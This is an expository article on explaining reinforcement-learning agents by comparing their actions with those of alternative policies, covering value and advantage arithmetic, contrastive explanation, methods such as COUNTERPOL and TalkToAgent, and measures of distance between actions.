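# Explaining a learned policy by comparing it with what other policies would do in the same state

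## What it means to compare policies in one state

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent (a program that acts in some environment) learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. Training produces a policy, a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every situation the agent may meet. In most current systems a neural network computes that rule, and nobody can read the reasons for an action from the network's weights. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers on explaining such agents. One approach is to run other policies in the same situation and compare their actions with the agent's, which doesn't require looking inside the network.

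Suppose a driving agent brakes on a city street. An engineer gives three other policies the same state, including the speeds and positions of everyone on the road. A policy that imitates human drivers brakes. A policy trained for speed steers left into the next lane. A fixed rule that repeats the previous action keeps driving as before.

An observer who sees only the braking cannot tell whether the agent is responding to an emergency or brakes at every junction. The three other actions help narrow this down. A rule that ignores the road would have carried on, so the agent did more than continue what it was doing. The left turn shows a second way to avoid whatever lay ahead. The imitation policy also brakes, so the braking is less likely to be a quirk of one agent's training, though policies trained on similar data can share a mistake. To judge whether braking was right, the observer also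 needs to know what each action would have led to, and reinforcement learning has standard terms for describing this.

### States, actions and what they are worth

A state $s$ describes the situation at one moment, and an action $a$ is one of the choices open to the agent there. A deterministic policy picks one action per state, $\pi(s)=a$. A random (or stochastic) policy assigns each action a probability, $\pi(a\mid s)$, and draws from them, so that it may brake today and steer tomorrow in exactly the same state. After each action the environment moves to a new state and pays out a reward, a number $r$. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, describe the aim of the whole exercise as a policy that approximately maximises long-term reward. "Long-term" usually involves a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which shrinks later rewards: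 the agent's return is $r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\dots$

The value of a state is the return to expect from it under a given policy:

$$V^\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\dots \mid s_0=s\right].$$

The Q-value fixes the first action too:

$$Q^\pi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\dots \mid s_0=s,\ a_0=a\right].$$

In $Q^\pi(s,a)$, the first action $a$ can be any action, and the agent follows $\pi$ from the next state on. Subtracting $V^\pi(s)$ gives the advantage, $A^\pi(s,a)=Q^\pi(s,a)-V^\pi(s)$, which *Towards Better Training Signal* (2026) describes as the benefit of an action relative to the policy's average action in that state.

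Suppose the car earns 1 point for each step of progress, a collision subtracts 100 points and ends the drive, and the discount factor is $\gamma=0.9$. A clear road then has a value of $1+0.9+0.81+\dots=10$.

- Braking gives up two steps of progress and then leaves the road clear, so its Q-value is $0.81\times 10=8.1$.
- Steering left gives up one step and, because of a car further back in that lane, carries a 1 per cent risk of a collision on the next: $0.9\times(0.99\times 10-0.01\times 100)=8.01$.
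- Carrying on earns its point at once, with a 20 per cent risk of a collision on the next step: $1+0.9\times(0.8\times 10-0.2\times 100)=-9.8$.

The agent brakes, so the state's value under its policy is 8.1. The advantages are 0 for braking, −0.09 for steering left and −17.9 for carrying on. Two of the three alternative policies choose a different action from the agent. Steering left would do almost as well as braking, but carrying on has a one-in-five risk of a collision.

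A deterministic policy's own action always has an advantage of zero. A random policy's value is an average over the actions it might take, so those actions can have nonzero advantages. If the agent tossed a coin between braking and steering left in this state, $V$ would be 8.055 and braking would have an advantage of 0.045.

The greedy action in a state is the one with the highest Q-value, and a greedy policy always takes it. If the Q-values are those of an optimal policy, acting greedily on them is also optimal, a well-known result restated in *The many faces of optimism* (2008). Trained agents rarely have such Q-values and rely instead on a network's estimates. Gajcin and Dusparic warn in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that these estimates can be inexact and hard to compare between agents. An alternative policy's action may therefore have a positive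 true advantage, in which case the comparison has found a mistake by the agent.

The last of the basic quantities is visit frequency, also called occupancy. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, define it as

$$\rho_\pi(s)=P(s_0=s)+\gamma P(s_1=s)+\gamma^2P(s_2=s)+\dots$$

where $s_t$ is the state at step $t$ when the agent follows $\pi$. A state that the car reaches with certainty at step 10, and at no other time, counts for $0.9^{10}$, or about 0.35. Some authors multiply everything by $1-\gamma$ so that the frequencies sum to one.

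Visit frequency and advantage together give an identity that Schulman and colleagues take from earlier work by Kakade and Langford. Write $J$ for the expected return from the start, $\pi$ for the original agent and $\mu$ for an alternative policy. Then

$$J(\mu)-J(\pi)=\sum_s \rho_\mu(s)\sum_a \mu(a\mid s)\,A^\pi(s,a).$$

The proof uses the fact that the advantage at step $t$ is the expected value of $r_t+\gamma V^\pi(s_{t+1})-V^\pi(s_t)$. Summing these terms with discounting along a run of $\mu$ cancels every $V^\pi$ except the first, which leaves the return of $\mu$ minus the value of $\pi$ from the starting state.

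When two deterministic policies $\mu$ and $\pi$ choose the same action in a state, the advantage is zero and the state adds nothing to the sum in the identity. The whole difference in performance therefore comes from disagreement states, the states in which the policies choose differently, and only from those that $\mu$ visits. This is a fairly strong reason to look at disagreements first, although, as the left turn shows, not every disagreement is worth looking at.

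### The unspoken "rather than that"

Another reason to compare policies is that people who ask why something happened usually have an alternative in mind, whether or not they mention it. The philosopher Peter Lipton's *Making a Difference* gives the example of a famine in India. A peasant may attribute it to the drought, and a World Health Organization official to the government's failure to stock food. Both can be right, because the peasant is asking why there is a famine this year rather than in other years, and the official is asking why there is one in India rather than elsewhere.

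A contrastive explanation answers a question of the form "why this rather than that?" Miller's survey *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), which introduced many AI researchers to the literature on such explanations, follows Lipton in calling what happened the fact and the unrealised alternative the foil. If Elizabeth opened the door because she was hot, that explains why she opened it rather than leaving it closed. It does not explain why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning, because being hot is a reason to do either.

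Suppose a driving agent brakes when a pedestrian steps off the kerb. The pedestrian explains why it braked rather than carried on, but not why it braked rather than steered left, since steering left would also have avoided her. A car further back in the left lane might explain that. An alternative policy supplies the foil, which is the action that the agent's action is compared with. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (2022) defines an explanation relative to a known contrast policy. The explanation gives the agent's action where it differs from the contrast policy's, and reads "same as contrast" everywhere else.

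Lipton also compares contrastive explanation with John Stuart Mill's method of difference, a way of finding causes by comparing two cases that are alike in every respect but one. Ideally, Lipton adds, one would compare a case with itself in a world where the effect did not occur. This is impossible for a famine but routine for a policy in a simulator, where one can restore the state, swap the policy and run the simulation again. However, two trained networks differ in millions of weights, so the swap isolates the policy as a whole, not the feature of it that produced the braking. Comparing values can likewise show that braking was the better choice without showing that the network braked for that reason. Miller's survey calls the first justification and the second explanation.

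The best evidence on how much people gain from a contrast comes from a task without reinforcement learning. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, had people choose exercises for fictitious characters with the help of an AI system, and analysed results from 628 of them. One group saw only reasons for the system's recommendation. Another saw how the recommendation differed from the choice a model of ordinary people would make, which amounts to running a second decision rule on the same case. On later questions without help, adjusted for earlier performance, the contrast group got 47 per cent right and the other group 39 per cent. Accuracy while the help was available did not differ significantly. With a randomly chosen alternative as the foil, the later score was 41 per cent. The difference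 between 41 and 47 per cent was only marginally significant, so it only hints that the choice of foil matters.

Other results are less favourable. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, studied agents programmed with explicit beliefs and goals. Explaining why such an agent fetched its own staff card on the way to the coffee machine involves six relevant factors, but explaining why it fetched its own card instead of a colleague's involves only two. Participants showed some preference for the contrastive answers, but there was no clear benefit from explaining at all, and in some situations a full explanation did worse than none. In *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (2026), supervisors of a ship's collision-avoidance system said they liked having an alternative manoeuvre beside the proposed one, but this is a reported preference rather than a measured improvement in their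 decisions.

Miller's survey also reports a dissenting view from the philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber, who hold that some why-questions, typically those people ask out of curiosity, have no foil. An observer who wants to know, step by step, how the braking came about will not learn it from a comparison of policies.

### Changing the policy, changing the state, highlighting the inputs

Comparing policies means holding the state fixed and varying the policy. Better-known methods keep the policy fixed and look for the smallest change to the state that would change the action. In *Counterfactual States for Atari Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, Olson and colleagues (2019) take a Space Invaders frame in which the agent moves right and generate a similar frame in which it would shoot. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021)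 gives a fuller account and treats the task as an optimisation problem. The program searches a compressed representation of the game for the point nearest to the original at which the desired action becomes the most probable one, then decodes that point into an image. For a car that stopped for a pedestrian, such a method might show that the car would have carried on if the pedestrian had stood half a metre further back.

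The terminology is inconsistent. "Counterfactual explanation" usually means changing the state, and Saulières defines it that way. But *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the term to alternative actions or policies that would have led to better outcomes. Lee (2022), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents by Policy Comparison*, likewise calls a switch of policy counterfactual reasoning. It is safer to check whether a method varies the state, the action or the policy than to rely on its name.

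Lee proposed comparing policies after first trying to explain agents by changing the state. Lee and colleagues made meaningful changes to states of the maze game Amidar, such as moving the player's starting point or filling in parts of the maze, and found that trained agents did badly in them. In the worst cases the agent mostly stood still, and its network consistently overestimated the value of the unfamiliar states. Lee concluded that the agents' behaviour in these states gave little insight into their ordinary decisions, and proposed changing the policy instead. The argument is a good one, but it also applies to the alternative policy, because a network may respond just as poorly in a state that it would never have reached itself.

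Saliency maps, the other common method, highlight the parts of the input that most influenced the action. One way to make them is to blur a patch of the image and measure how much the agent's output changes. Gajcin and Dusparic describe an experiment in which Greydanus and colleagues added pixels to Atari frames that indicated an expert's likely move. The agent scored well, and the saliency map showed that it relied on those pixels. A comparison of actions could easily have missed this, since the agent would have chosen the same actions as a good policy, but for a bad reason. However, a map that highlights the pedestrian doesn't show whether steering left would have worked as well. Gajcin and Dusparic object that such maps explain an action by the current input alone and leave out the agent's goals and plans.

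### Four steps from a disagreement to an explanation

The first step in comparing policies is to choose the alternatives, which may be other trained agents, imitations of people or simple default rules. The explanation can then contrast the policy's action only with the actions these alternatives would take. The second step is to measure how far apart the actions are. Checking whether they differ is enough for braking and steering, but not for two settings of the brake pedal, nor for random policies, which can draw different actions from identical probabilities. The third step is to compare the consequences, because distance is a poor guide to them. For example, steering left moves the car a lot but loses only 0.09 points. The last step is to present the result in a form people can use.

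Published methods make this comparison in different ways. *Policy Optimization with Sparse Global Contrastive Explanations* (2022) starts with two policies, a current one and a proposed replacement. It finds the states where they diverge, groups these into regions a person can interpret, compares the expected outcomes and combines the two comparisons into one explanation. *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences* (van der Waa et al., 2018) simulates a policy for a set number of steps and translates what happens into concepts a user would recognise. Gajcin and Dusparic describe its contrastive version, which runs the agent's policy and a foil policy from the same state and reports the outcomes that only the agent's path contains.

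The finished explanation for the braking car could be that repeating the last action would have scored about 18 points lower than braking, because of a one-in-five chance of a collision, and that steering left would have done almost as well as braking.

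## Where the alternative policies come from

Suppose an agent driving on a motorway keeps two seconds behind the car in front. In the same state, a reckless policy would close the gap to half a second, and a timid one would let it grow to five. Compared with the reckless policy, the agent looks cautious, and the reason for its choice is that at half a second it could not stop in time if the car in front braked. The agent looks bold when compared with the timid policy, and the reason is then that a five-second gap loses time and lets other cars cut in. Both reasons can be right, but someone who saw only one would probably misjudge how the agent drives.

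The choice of alternative policy determines which question the explanation answers. Published alternatives range from a one-line rule to policies that can take more than 100,000 simulated runs to find.

### Default actions

The simplest alternative is a default action, a fixed choice that needs no training. *Ranking Policy Decisions* (Pouget, Chockler and colleagues, 2020) tries two defaults. One repeats the previous action, so strictly speaking the state must include that action. The other picks a random action the first time the agent reaches a state and repeats it on later visits. According to the paper, the default could also be a full policy, and the user chooses which default to use.

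Comparing the agent's action with a default action helps show whether the agent had a decision to make. In a grid maze, an agent walking down a straight corridor does what the repeat rule would do, but its action differs from the rule's where it has to turn. Pouget and colleagues use such comparisons to rank states by how much the agent's decisions matter.

They also give an example of how the default affects the answer. In CartPole, a standard test problem, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. Treating a pole leaning left and a pole leaning right as mirror images makes sense if the default is the repeat rule, but not if it is "move right", because a push to the right straightens a pole that leans right and topples one that leans left. With "move right" as the default, the agent's decisions would look more important whenever the pole leaned left, even though the agent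 had not changed.

Pouget and colleagues measured how well an agent scored across a larger set of games when it kept its own actions only in the highest-ranked states. In most games, replacing the repeat rule with random actions as the default changed the results by 10 per cent or less. The explanation for a single state could still change, though, as it does with the pole.

The main weakness of a default policy is that it is easy to outperform. Braking is better than following a rule that ignores the road, but this doesn't show that it is better than what a competent driver would have done.

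### Policies that people know or describe

Users often have a better alternative in mind. In *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, the contrast policy only has to be familiar to the user and need not come from reinforcement learning. It could be whatever the user would have done without the agent. If that policy already exists as an old controller or a written procedure, it takes almost no work to use. If it has never been written down, someone has to turn it into a program.

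One way to get an alternative policy is to build it from the user's question, such as "why didn't you steer left when the lane was free?" The method in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences* builds a second Q-function that values only the states and actions in the question, here steering left when there is room. It adds this to the agent's own Q-function and uses the result to choose the actions of the alternative policy, called the foil. The foil can still depart from the user's suggestion where another action yields more reward in the long run. Another setting controls how many states the foil covers, starting from the current one.

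If the bonus is too small, the foil acts the same as the agent, and comparing them doesn't answer the user's question. The size needed depends on the action. If one simply adds the two Q-functions, a bonus of 0.1 is enough to make the braking car in the earlier example steer left, because braking was worth only 0.09 more than steering left. Making the car carry on would take a bonus of about 18.

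A more recent approach uses language models to write the alternative. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TalkToAgent*, let a user describe an alternative in ordinary words, and handle three sorts of request. For "what if we set pump 1 to 2.5 volts?", the system holds that action for a chosen period. For a vaguer request such as "more conservative", it adjusts the agent's own actions with a smoothing factor $\alpha$:

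$$a_t^{\text{new}}=a_{t-1}^{\text{new}}+\alpha\left(a_t-a_{t-1}^{\text{new}}\right).$$

Here $a_t$ is the agent's action at step $t$. If the pump was at 4 volts and the agent raises it to 6, then $\alpha=0.3$ gives a cautious 4.6 volts and $\alpha=1.5$ gives an aggressive 7. For "opposite" behaviour, a variant of the formula reverses the agent's changes, measured from the start of the period, so the pump would drop to 2 volts with $\alpha=-1$.

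Requests for a different control strategy need new code. A user might ask "why don't we use an on-off controller instead?", meaning one that switches the pump between two fixed voltages. The system then proceeds as follows:

1. A language model acting as coordinator works out what sort of request this is and passes on instructions.
2. A coder model writes the policy as a Python program, keeping close to the structure of the existing policy code.
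3. The system runs the program. If it crashes, a debugger model reads the code and the error message and writes guidance for another attempt.
4. If it runs, an evaluator model checks whether it does what the user asked, and a mismatch also sends it back for repair.
5. Once the program passes, a simulator runs it from the chosen moment, and an explainer model describes how the outcome differs from the agent's.

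Kim and colleagues tested this on a simulated plant with four connected water tanks and two pumps, where the agent has to hold the two lower tanks at set levels. GPT-4.1 sorted 97.5 per cent of 90 test questions into the right type when its instructions included a few examples. For the requests that needed new code, the system had up to ten attempts at each of ten policies, and the researchers repeated the test seven times. The debugger reduced the number of attempts and failures. Without it, the system often repeated the same error.

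In one case the agent had briefly moved the water level in the first tank the wrong way, and the researchers asked for the opposite behaviour. That eased the problem in the first tank at once but made it worse in the second, and overall control suffered. The agent had taken its odd-looking action because the pumps affect both tanks.

Code that runs may not implement the policy the user meant, and the evaluator is also a language model, so it could misinterpret the request in the same way as the coder. A simple rule, such as an on-off controller, has the advantage that an engineer can read it. The method also needs a simulator, and these tests cover only one plant.

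### The same training with a different reward, or less of it

Users may know what they want from an agent without knowing which actions would achieve it. Training a second agent on the same task with a different reward can then provide an alternative policy. *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Gajcin, Nair and colleagues, 2021) compares two policies that give different weights to the objectives of one task. Such a comparison can show what the agent's reward led it to favour, but each alternative requires a full training run.

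Two agents can differ in skill as well as in preference. If a policy trained for speed overtakes where the original agent waits, it may do so because its reward puts more weight on time, or because it never learned to wait. Gajcin and colleagues propose a way to separate the two and build their explanations only from the differences in preference. Training another copy with the original reward would be a useful extra check, since two copies can act differently by chance without differing in preference.

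In *Explaining Black Box Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Policies*, Movin, Junior and colleagues (2023) ask what an agent would need to do differently to achieve an outcome it did not pursue. They express that outcome as an alternative reward and train a second policy, called a counterfactual policy, to show in which states the agent could have acted differently and reached it. The original agent can remain a black box. In *What are my options?*, Brindise, Hebbar and colleagues (2025) group this method with others that use reward shaping, in which extra rewards draw an agent towards chosen waypoints.

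Suppose a delivery van's agent learned to arrive as early as possible, but the owner would prefer the van to arrive with half its battery left. A policy trained for that outcome might drive the same way in town and more slowly on the motorway. The explanation would then be a list of motorway states with a slower speed beside each. These differences are not mistakes by the agent. Slowing down has a negative advantage under the reward for arriving early and a positive one under the reward for saving battery, so anyone comparing values has to specify which reward they are using. Movin and colleagues tested their method in two experiments with different uses and report that the results suggest it can provide interpretable explanations.

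An early copy of the agent can serve as the alternative policy, which takes little extra work because developers commonly save copies during training. Comparing the two shows what the agent has learned since the copy was saved. In preliminary work on CartPole, Pouget and colleagues compared a high-scoring and a low-scoring policy in the 10 per cent of states they ranked as most important, and found that the two chose the same action 80 per cent of the time. They suggest that agents learn what to do in the most important states first. If this holds more widely, comparison with an early copy would help explain the agent's later refinements but would show little about its most important decisions.

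### The smallest change that reaches a target

Training for a new outcome from scratch can produce a policy that differs from the agent in many states where the outcome didn't require it. A list of all those disagreements would bury the few that mattered. Deshmukh, Srivatsan and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Explanation Policies in RL*, deal with this directly. Their method, COUNTERPOL, searches for the least change to a policy that would bring its expected return to a chosen level, which can be higher or lower than the present one. With $\pi$ for the original policy and $\mu$ for the alternative, the objective is

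$$\min_\mu\ \left|J(\mu)-R_{\text{target}}\right|+k\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\mu).$$

The first term is the gap between the alternative's return and the target. The second is the KL divergence, averaged over the states that the alternative visits. KL divergence is zero when two policies give every action the same probability, and it grows as the probabilities move apart. The weight $k$ sets the balance between the two terms.

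The KL term penalizes every change in the action probabilities. Without it, any policy with the right return would do, including one that drives in a completely different way. Changing the policy in a state where all actions are worth the same adds to the penalty without affecting the return, so the way to reach the target return with the smallest penalty is to change the policy where advantages are large. This makes the result useful as an explanation, because the two policies should differ in the states where a small change has a large effect on the return.

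The search begins with a copy of the agent. At each step the program runs the copy for several episodes, usually ten, and averages the returns. If the average is close enough to the target, the search stops. Otherwise the program adjusts the copy's network to move the return closer to the target, while the KL term pulls the copy back towards the original.

In practice, the KL term's pull toward the original agent can be strong enough to keep the copy from ever reaching the target. In most of their experiments, Deshmukh and colleagues therefore replace the reference policy in that term with the current copy after every ten adjustments. This solves the problem, but after the first replacement the objective penalises distance only from the most recent reference, not from the original agent. Many small steps can then add up to a large change, so the resulting policy isn't always the one nearest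 the original.

The replacement also leads to the paper's main theoretical result. If the target is the highest possible return, no policy can exceed it, so the gap is $R_{\text{target}}-J(\mu)$. Since $R_{\text{target}}$ is a constant, minimising the objective means maximising $J(\mu)-k\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, which is how trust-region methods, a standard family of training algorithms, improve a policy. Setting COUNTERPOL's target to the highest possible return therefore amounts to continuing the agent's training. COUNTERPOL offers something different when the target is more modest or is below the present return.

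In CartPole, where the agent earns a point for every step the pole stays up, the method got within about 7 points of every target. The work involved varied enormously:

| Starting return | Target | Return reached | Reference policies used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 235.6 | 250 | 245.0 | 10 |
| 235.6 | 450 | 450.6 | 303 |
| 368.2 | 50 | 48.2 | 108 |
| 368.2 | 250 | 245.5 | 1,340 |
| 500.0 | 450 | 452.1 | 557 |

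Deshmukh and colleagues see a trend towards less work when the target return is close to the starting return, but there are clear exceptions. Starting from a return of 368.2, reaching 250 took twelve times as long as reaching 50. With ten adjustments per reference policy and ten episodes per adjustment, the shortest search in the table used about 1,000 episodes and the longest about 134,000.

In Lunar Lander, a game in which a small craft has to land between two flags, the original policy scored 50 on average. The craft started slowly, fell quickly after about half the distance and came down near the right flag. Under the alternative policy for a target of 100, it descended evenly and landed further left, between the flags. Under the one for 150, it also slowed down before touching the ground. For a target of 0, it started fast, went into free fall and landed outside the flags. In another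 experiment, a two-legged walker that knelt on its right leg under the original policy walked upright when the target was higher and knelt even more when it was lower. These descriptions are the researchers' own interpretations of pictures from a few runs, and they did not test whether other people would draw the same lessons.

*BXRL* (2026) extends the objective from a target return to a target for any measurable behaviour. In its example, a driving agent's collision measure should fall from 0.7 to 0.1. The method aims for an answer such as that the policy needs to shift probability from "faster" to "slower" when the vehicle ahead is close and can otherwise stay as it is. This is much closer to what an engineer would want than a target score. *BXRL* also warns that several policies may be equally close to the original, and that the search may find a different one depending on where it starts.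 An explanation of this type therefore describes one sufficient change, which may not be the only one.

"Smallest" can also refer to the total change in actions over a run. *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* starts from a recorded run and trains a policy to earn more reward while keeping that total small. In an example with blood glucose control, an hour of insulin doses earned a reward of 12.8, and a slightly different sequence earned 13.7. The new sequence also followed a fixed rule to inject 0.03 units whenever glucose fell below a threshold. The method enforces such rules by using them to choose actions in the states they cover and training the policy only on the other states.

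AIhub's *Exploring counterfactuals in continuous-action reinforcement learning* (2025), a summary by one of the researchers, reports better sequences in over 50 to 80 per cent of test cases. A case counts as a success if any one of several attempts beats the recorded run. Running the original policy again could sometimes do that by luck, so the success rate means little unless it is compared with the results of such reruns, which the researchers used as their baseline.

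*Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2021) limits the number of changed actions instead. It searches the policies that depart from a recorded run at most $k$ times for the one with the best outcome. It enforces the limit by making the policy's choice depend on how many changes the policy has already made. A doctor reviewing a treatment may find it more useful to see two decisions that could have been different than a slight adjustment to every dose. But the limit doesn't restrict how large each change can be.

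### Several good policies that behave differently

All the methods so far produce one alternative for each question, but a user who dislikes an agent's plan may want to know what other reasonable plans there are. Diverse Near-Optimal Alternatives, a method Brindise and colleagues designed for agents that move through space, searches for policies that take visibly different routes from the current state but lose little value.

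The method divides the space into corridors, which are chains of neighbouring square cells with a finishing edge at the far end. It then sets up a separate learning problem for each corridor, with this reward:

$$R_L(s,a)=\begin{cases}R(s,a) & \text{inside the corridor,}\\ (1-\gamma)\,V^*(s) & \text{at the finishing edge,}\\ 0 & \text{anywhere else.}\end{cases}$$

$V^*(s)$ is the value of state $s$ under an optimal policy. An agent that reaches the finishing edge stays there and collects $(1-\gamma)V^*(s)$ at every step, for a discounted total of $V^*(s)$. If $\gamma=0.9$ and $V^*(s)=10$, it collects 1 point per step forever. Brindise and colleagues call this the "happily-ever-after" reward because the total is what the agent would earn by behaving optimally from then on. An agent that leaves the corridor gets no further reward.

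The finished alternative follows the policy learned for the corridor until the agent reaches the corridor's end or leaves it, then switches to the optimal policy. The method keeps this alternative if its value from the starting state is at least $\varepsilon$ times the optimal value, so $\varepsilon=0.99$ allows a loss of up to 1 per cent.

There is no need to measure the value of the finished alternative directly, because Brindise and colleagues prove that it is at least as high as the value in the corridor problem:

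$$V_L(s)\le V^{\mu}(s).$$

The two problems give the same rewards inside the corridor and at its end. They differ only when the agent falls out, because the corridor problem then gives no reward, whereas the real agent follows the optimal policy and may still collect some. Therefore, if the corridor value passes the test, the real value must pass too. The proof requires that rewards are never negative, so as it stands it would not cover the earlier driving example, which has a 100-point penalty for a collision.

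A high average value could still hide an unreliable route, for example one that reaches the end in 1 per cent of runs and earns a huge reward when it does. A second result gives a minimum for the probability $P$ of getting through:

$$P\ \ge\ \frac{V_L(s)-r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)}{\gamma^{\tau}\,V^*_{\max}}.$$

Here $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward available inside the corridor, $V^*_{\max}$ is the highest value on the finishing edge, and the agent needs at least $\tau$ steps to reach that edge. Rewards inside the corridor can contribute at most $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ to the corridor's value. The rest must come from reaching the finishing edge, so the agent has to reach it often enough to make up the difference.

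Brindise and colleagues tested the method on a ten-by-ten version of Frozen Lake, in which an agent must cross ice from one corner to the opposite one without falling into holes. Each move goes in the intended direction 90 per cent of the time and slips to each side 5 per cent of the time. With corridors of five cells and $\varepsilon=0.99$, one option survived. Lowering $\varepsilon$ to 0.90 added a second, which took a different route and stopped short of the goal, so the agent would follow the optimal policy the rest of the way. The number of surviving options is also informative, because a state with only one leaves the agent little choice.

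Over 500 runs, the agent got through the first corridor 48.6 per cent of the time and the second 72.6 per cent. The guaranteed minimums were 34.1 and 26.2 per cent, so the bound is valid but loose. The second corridor's higher rate may partly reflect its length. It ends at least 9 steps from the start, while the first ends at least 15 steps away, and a longer corridor gives the agent more chances to slip out. Leaving a corridor is also not the same as falling into a hole, so the higher rate is weak evidence that the second route gives up some value for safety.

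The researchers also tried quality diversity, an established approach that evolves many policies and keeps the best one for each type of behaviour. Its best policy for the second corridor got through 38.2 per cent of the time, and its best for the first got through at most 1 per cent of the time. The approach identifies a policy by the route it takes, which works badly when slipping sends the same policy along different routes. The comparison was brief and used a basic implementation, so the size of the gap is not very reliable.

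The amount of computation is a bigger obstacle. In two dimensions there are up to 341 corridors of one to five cells, each with up to four finishing edges, and each edge requires a separate learning problem. The search drops a corridor as soon as it fails the $\varepsilon$ test, since no extension of it could pass, but the number of learning problems would still grow quickly with more dimensions or longer routes.

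Someone also has to define the corridors, and Brindise and colleagues expect this to depend heavily on the application. For the car that braked in the city street, corridors drawn along lanes would show the choice between braking and steering left, while corridors as wide as the street would hide it.

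## Measuring the distance between two actions

The simplest way to compare the original agent with an alternative policy is to check whether they choose the same action. The distance is 0 if they do and 1 if they don't. This works for an agent that picks from a short list of actions, such as brake, steer left and carry on, and it doesn't require knowing what the actions do.

Checking only whether two actions are identical treats all disagreements the same. If the possible actions include "brake gently", "brake hard" and "accelerate", then braking gently is as far from braking hard as it is from accelerating. For numerical actions the test is close to useless, because two networks will almost never output exactly the same steering angle. Rounding the angles first doesn't help much, because rounding to the nearest degree makes 2.4° and 2.6° different actions but 2.6° and 3.4° the same one.

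### Numbers, units and ranges

For numerical actions the usual choice is Euclidean distance:

$$d(a,b)=\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-b_i)^2}.$$

Here $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the components of the two actions, such as steering and acceleration.

Suppose a driving agent steers 2° to the left and sets its acceleration to −0.1, on a scale from −1 (full braking) to 1 (full power). One alternative policy steers 8° to the left with the same acceleration. Another keeps the steering at 2° but brakes at −0.9. The first policy's action is at a distance of 6 from the agent's and the second's is at 0.8, so the sharper turn looks like a much bigger disagreement than the harder braking.

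This result depends on the choice of units. In radians, 6° is about 0.1, so the hard braking would be the bigger disagreement even though the driving is the same. A common remedy is to divide each component by its range. If the steering runs from −30° to 30°, its range is 60°, and the range of the acceleration is 2. The distances are then $6/60=0.1$ for the steering and $0.8/2=0.4$ for the braking, which makes the braking the bigger disagreement.

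Dividing by the range removes the units, but the range still has to be chosen. On a motorway the agent may never steer more than 5° either way. Dividing by the 10° it actually uses gives the sharper turn a distance of 0.6, which ranks it first again. The full range is better for judging how large the difference is relative to what the car can do, and the range in use is better for judging how unusual the difference is. The ranking of disagreements may depend on this choice, so it is worth checking with both ranges.

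Some researchers set the weights by judgement. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) combines several differences between two moments in a game, including the positions of the player and of other characters. The researchers tried various weights and kept those that matched their own sense of which runs were similar. This is a reasonable way to get a measure that agrees with people, but the result depends on one game and a few people's judgement.

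Angles need one more correction. Headings of 350° and 10° are 20° apart, but subtracting one from the other gives 340°. The distance between two headings is

$$\min\left(|a-b|,\ 360^\circ-|a-b|\right).$$

This applies to directions that wrap around. It would be wrong for the steering above, where −30° and 30° are opposite extremes.

### Policies that choose at random

Two copies of the same random policy can draw different actions, so comparing the policies' action probabilities makes more sense than comparing the sampled actions. Let $p(a)$ and $q(a)$ be the probabilities that two policies give to action $a$ in the same state.

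Total variation is half the sum of the differences:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q)=\tfrac12\sum_a |p(a)-q(a)|.$$

The total variation distance between two policies' action probabilities, $p$ and $q$, is the amount of probability that would have to move between actions to turn $p$ into $q$. It ranges from 0 when the probabilities are identical to 1 when the policies have no action in common.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which COUNTERPOL uses to keep an alternative close to the original agent, is

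$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}.$$

For each action drawn from $p$, the logarithm measures how much more probable the action is under $p$ than under $q$, and the divergence is the average of these logarithms. *The Geometry Behind Diffusion and Flow Matching* (2026) points out that the divergence is infinite if $p$ gives some probability to an action to which $q$ gives none. The divergence between two deterministic policies that choose different actions is therefore infinite.

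The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids this by comparing each policy with their average, $m=(p+q)/2$:

$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q)=\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,m).$$

Because $m$ gives some probability to every action that either policy might take, the result is always finite. Its maximum is $\log 2$, or about 0.69 with natural logarithms. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) omits the two factors of $\tfrac{1}{2}$, which doubles every value, so it is worth checking the definition before comparing published numbers.

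All three measures can contradict a comparison of the policies' most probable actions, often called their greedy actions. Suppose the agent brakes with probability 0.51 and steers left with probability 0.49.

| Alternative policy | Same greedy action? | Total variation | KL from the agent | Jensen–Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.49, 0.51) | No | 0.02 | 0.0008 | 0.0002 |
| (0.99, 0.01) | Yes | 0.48 | 1.57 | 0.19 |

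The policy with a different greedy action has almost the same action probabilities as the agent, while the policy with the same greedy action has very different ones. Which comparison to use depends on how the agent chooses its actions. If it samples them at random, the probabilities describe its behaviour. If it always takes the most probable action, as many agents do after training, it would brake where the first alternative would steer left. The total variation of 0.02 is still useful in that case, because it shows that a tiny change in either network could remove the disagreement.

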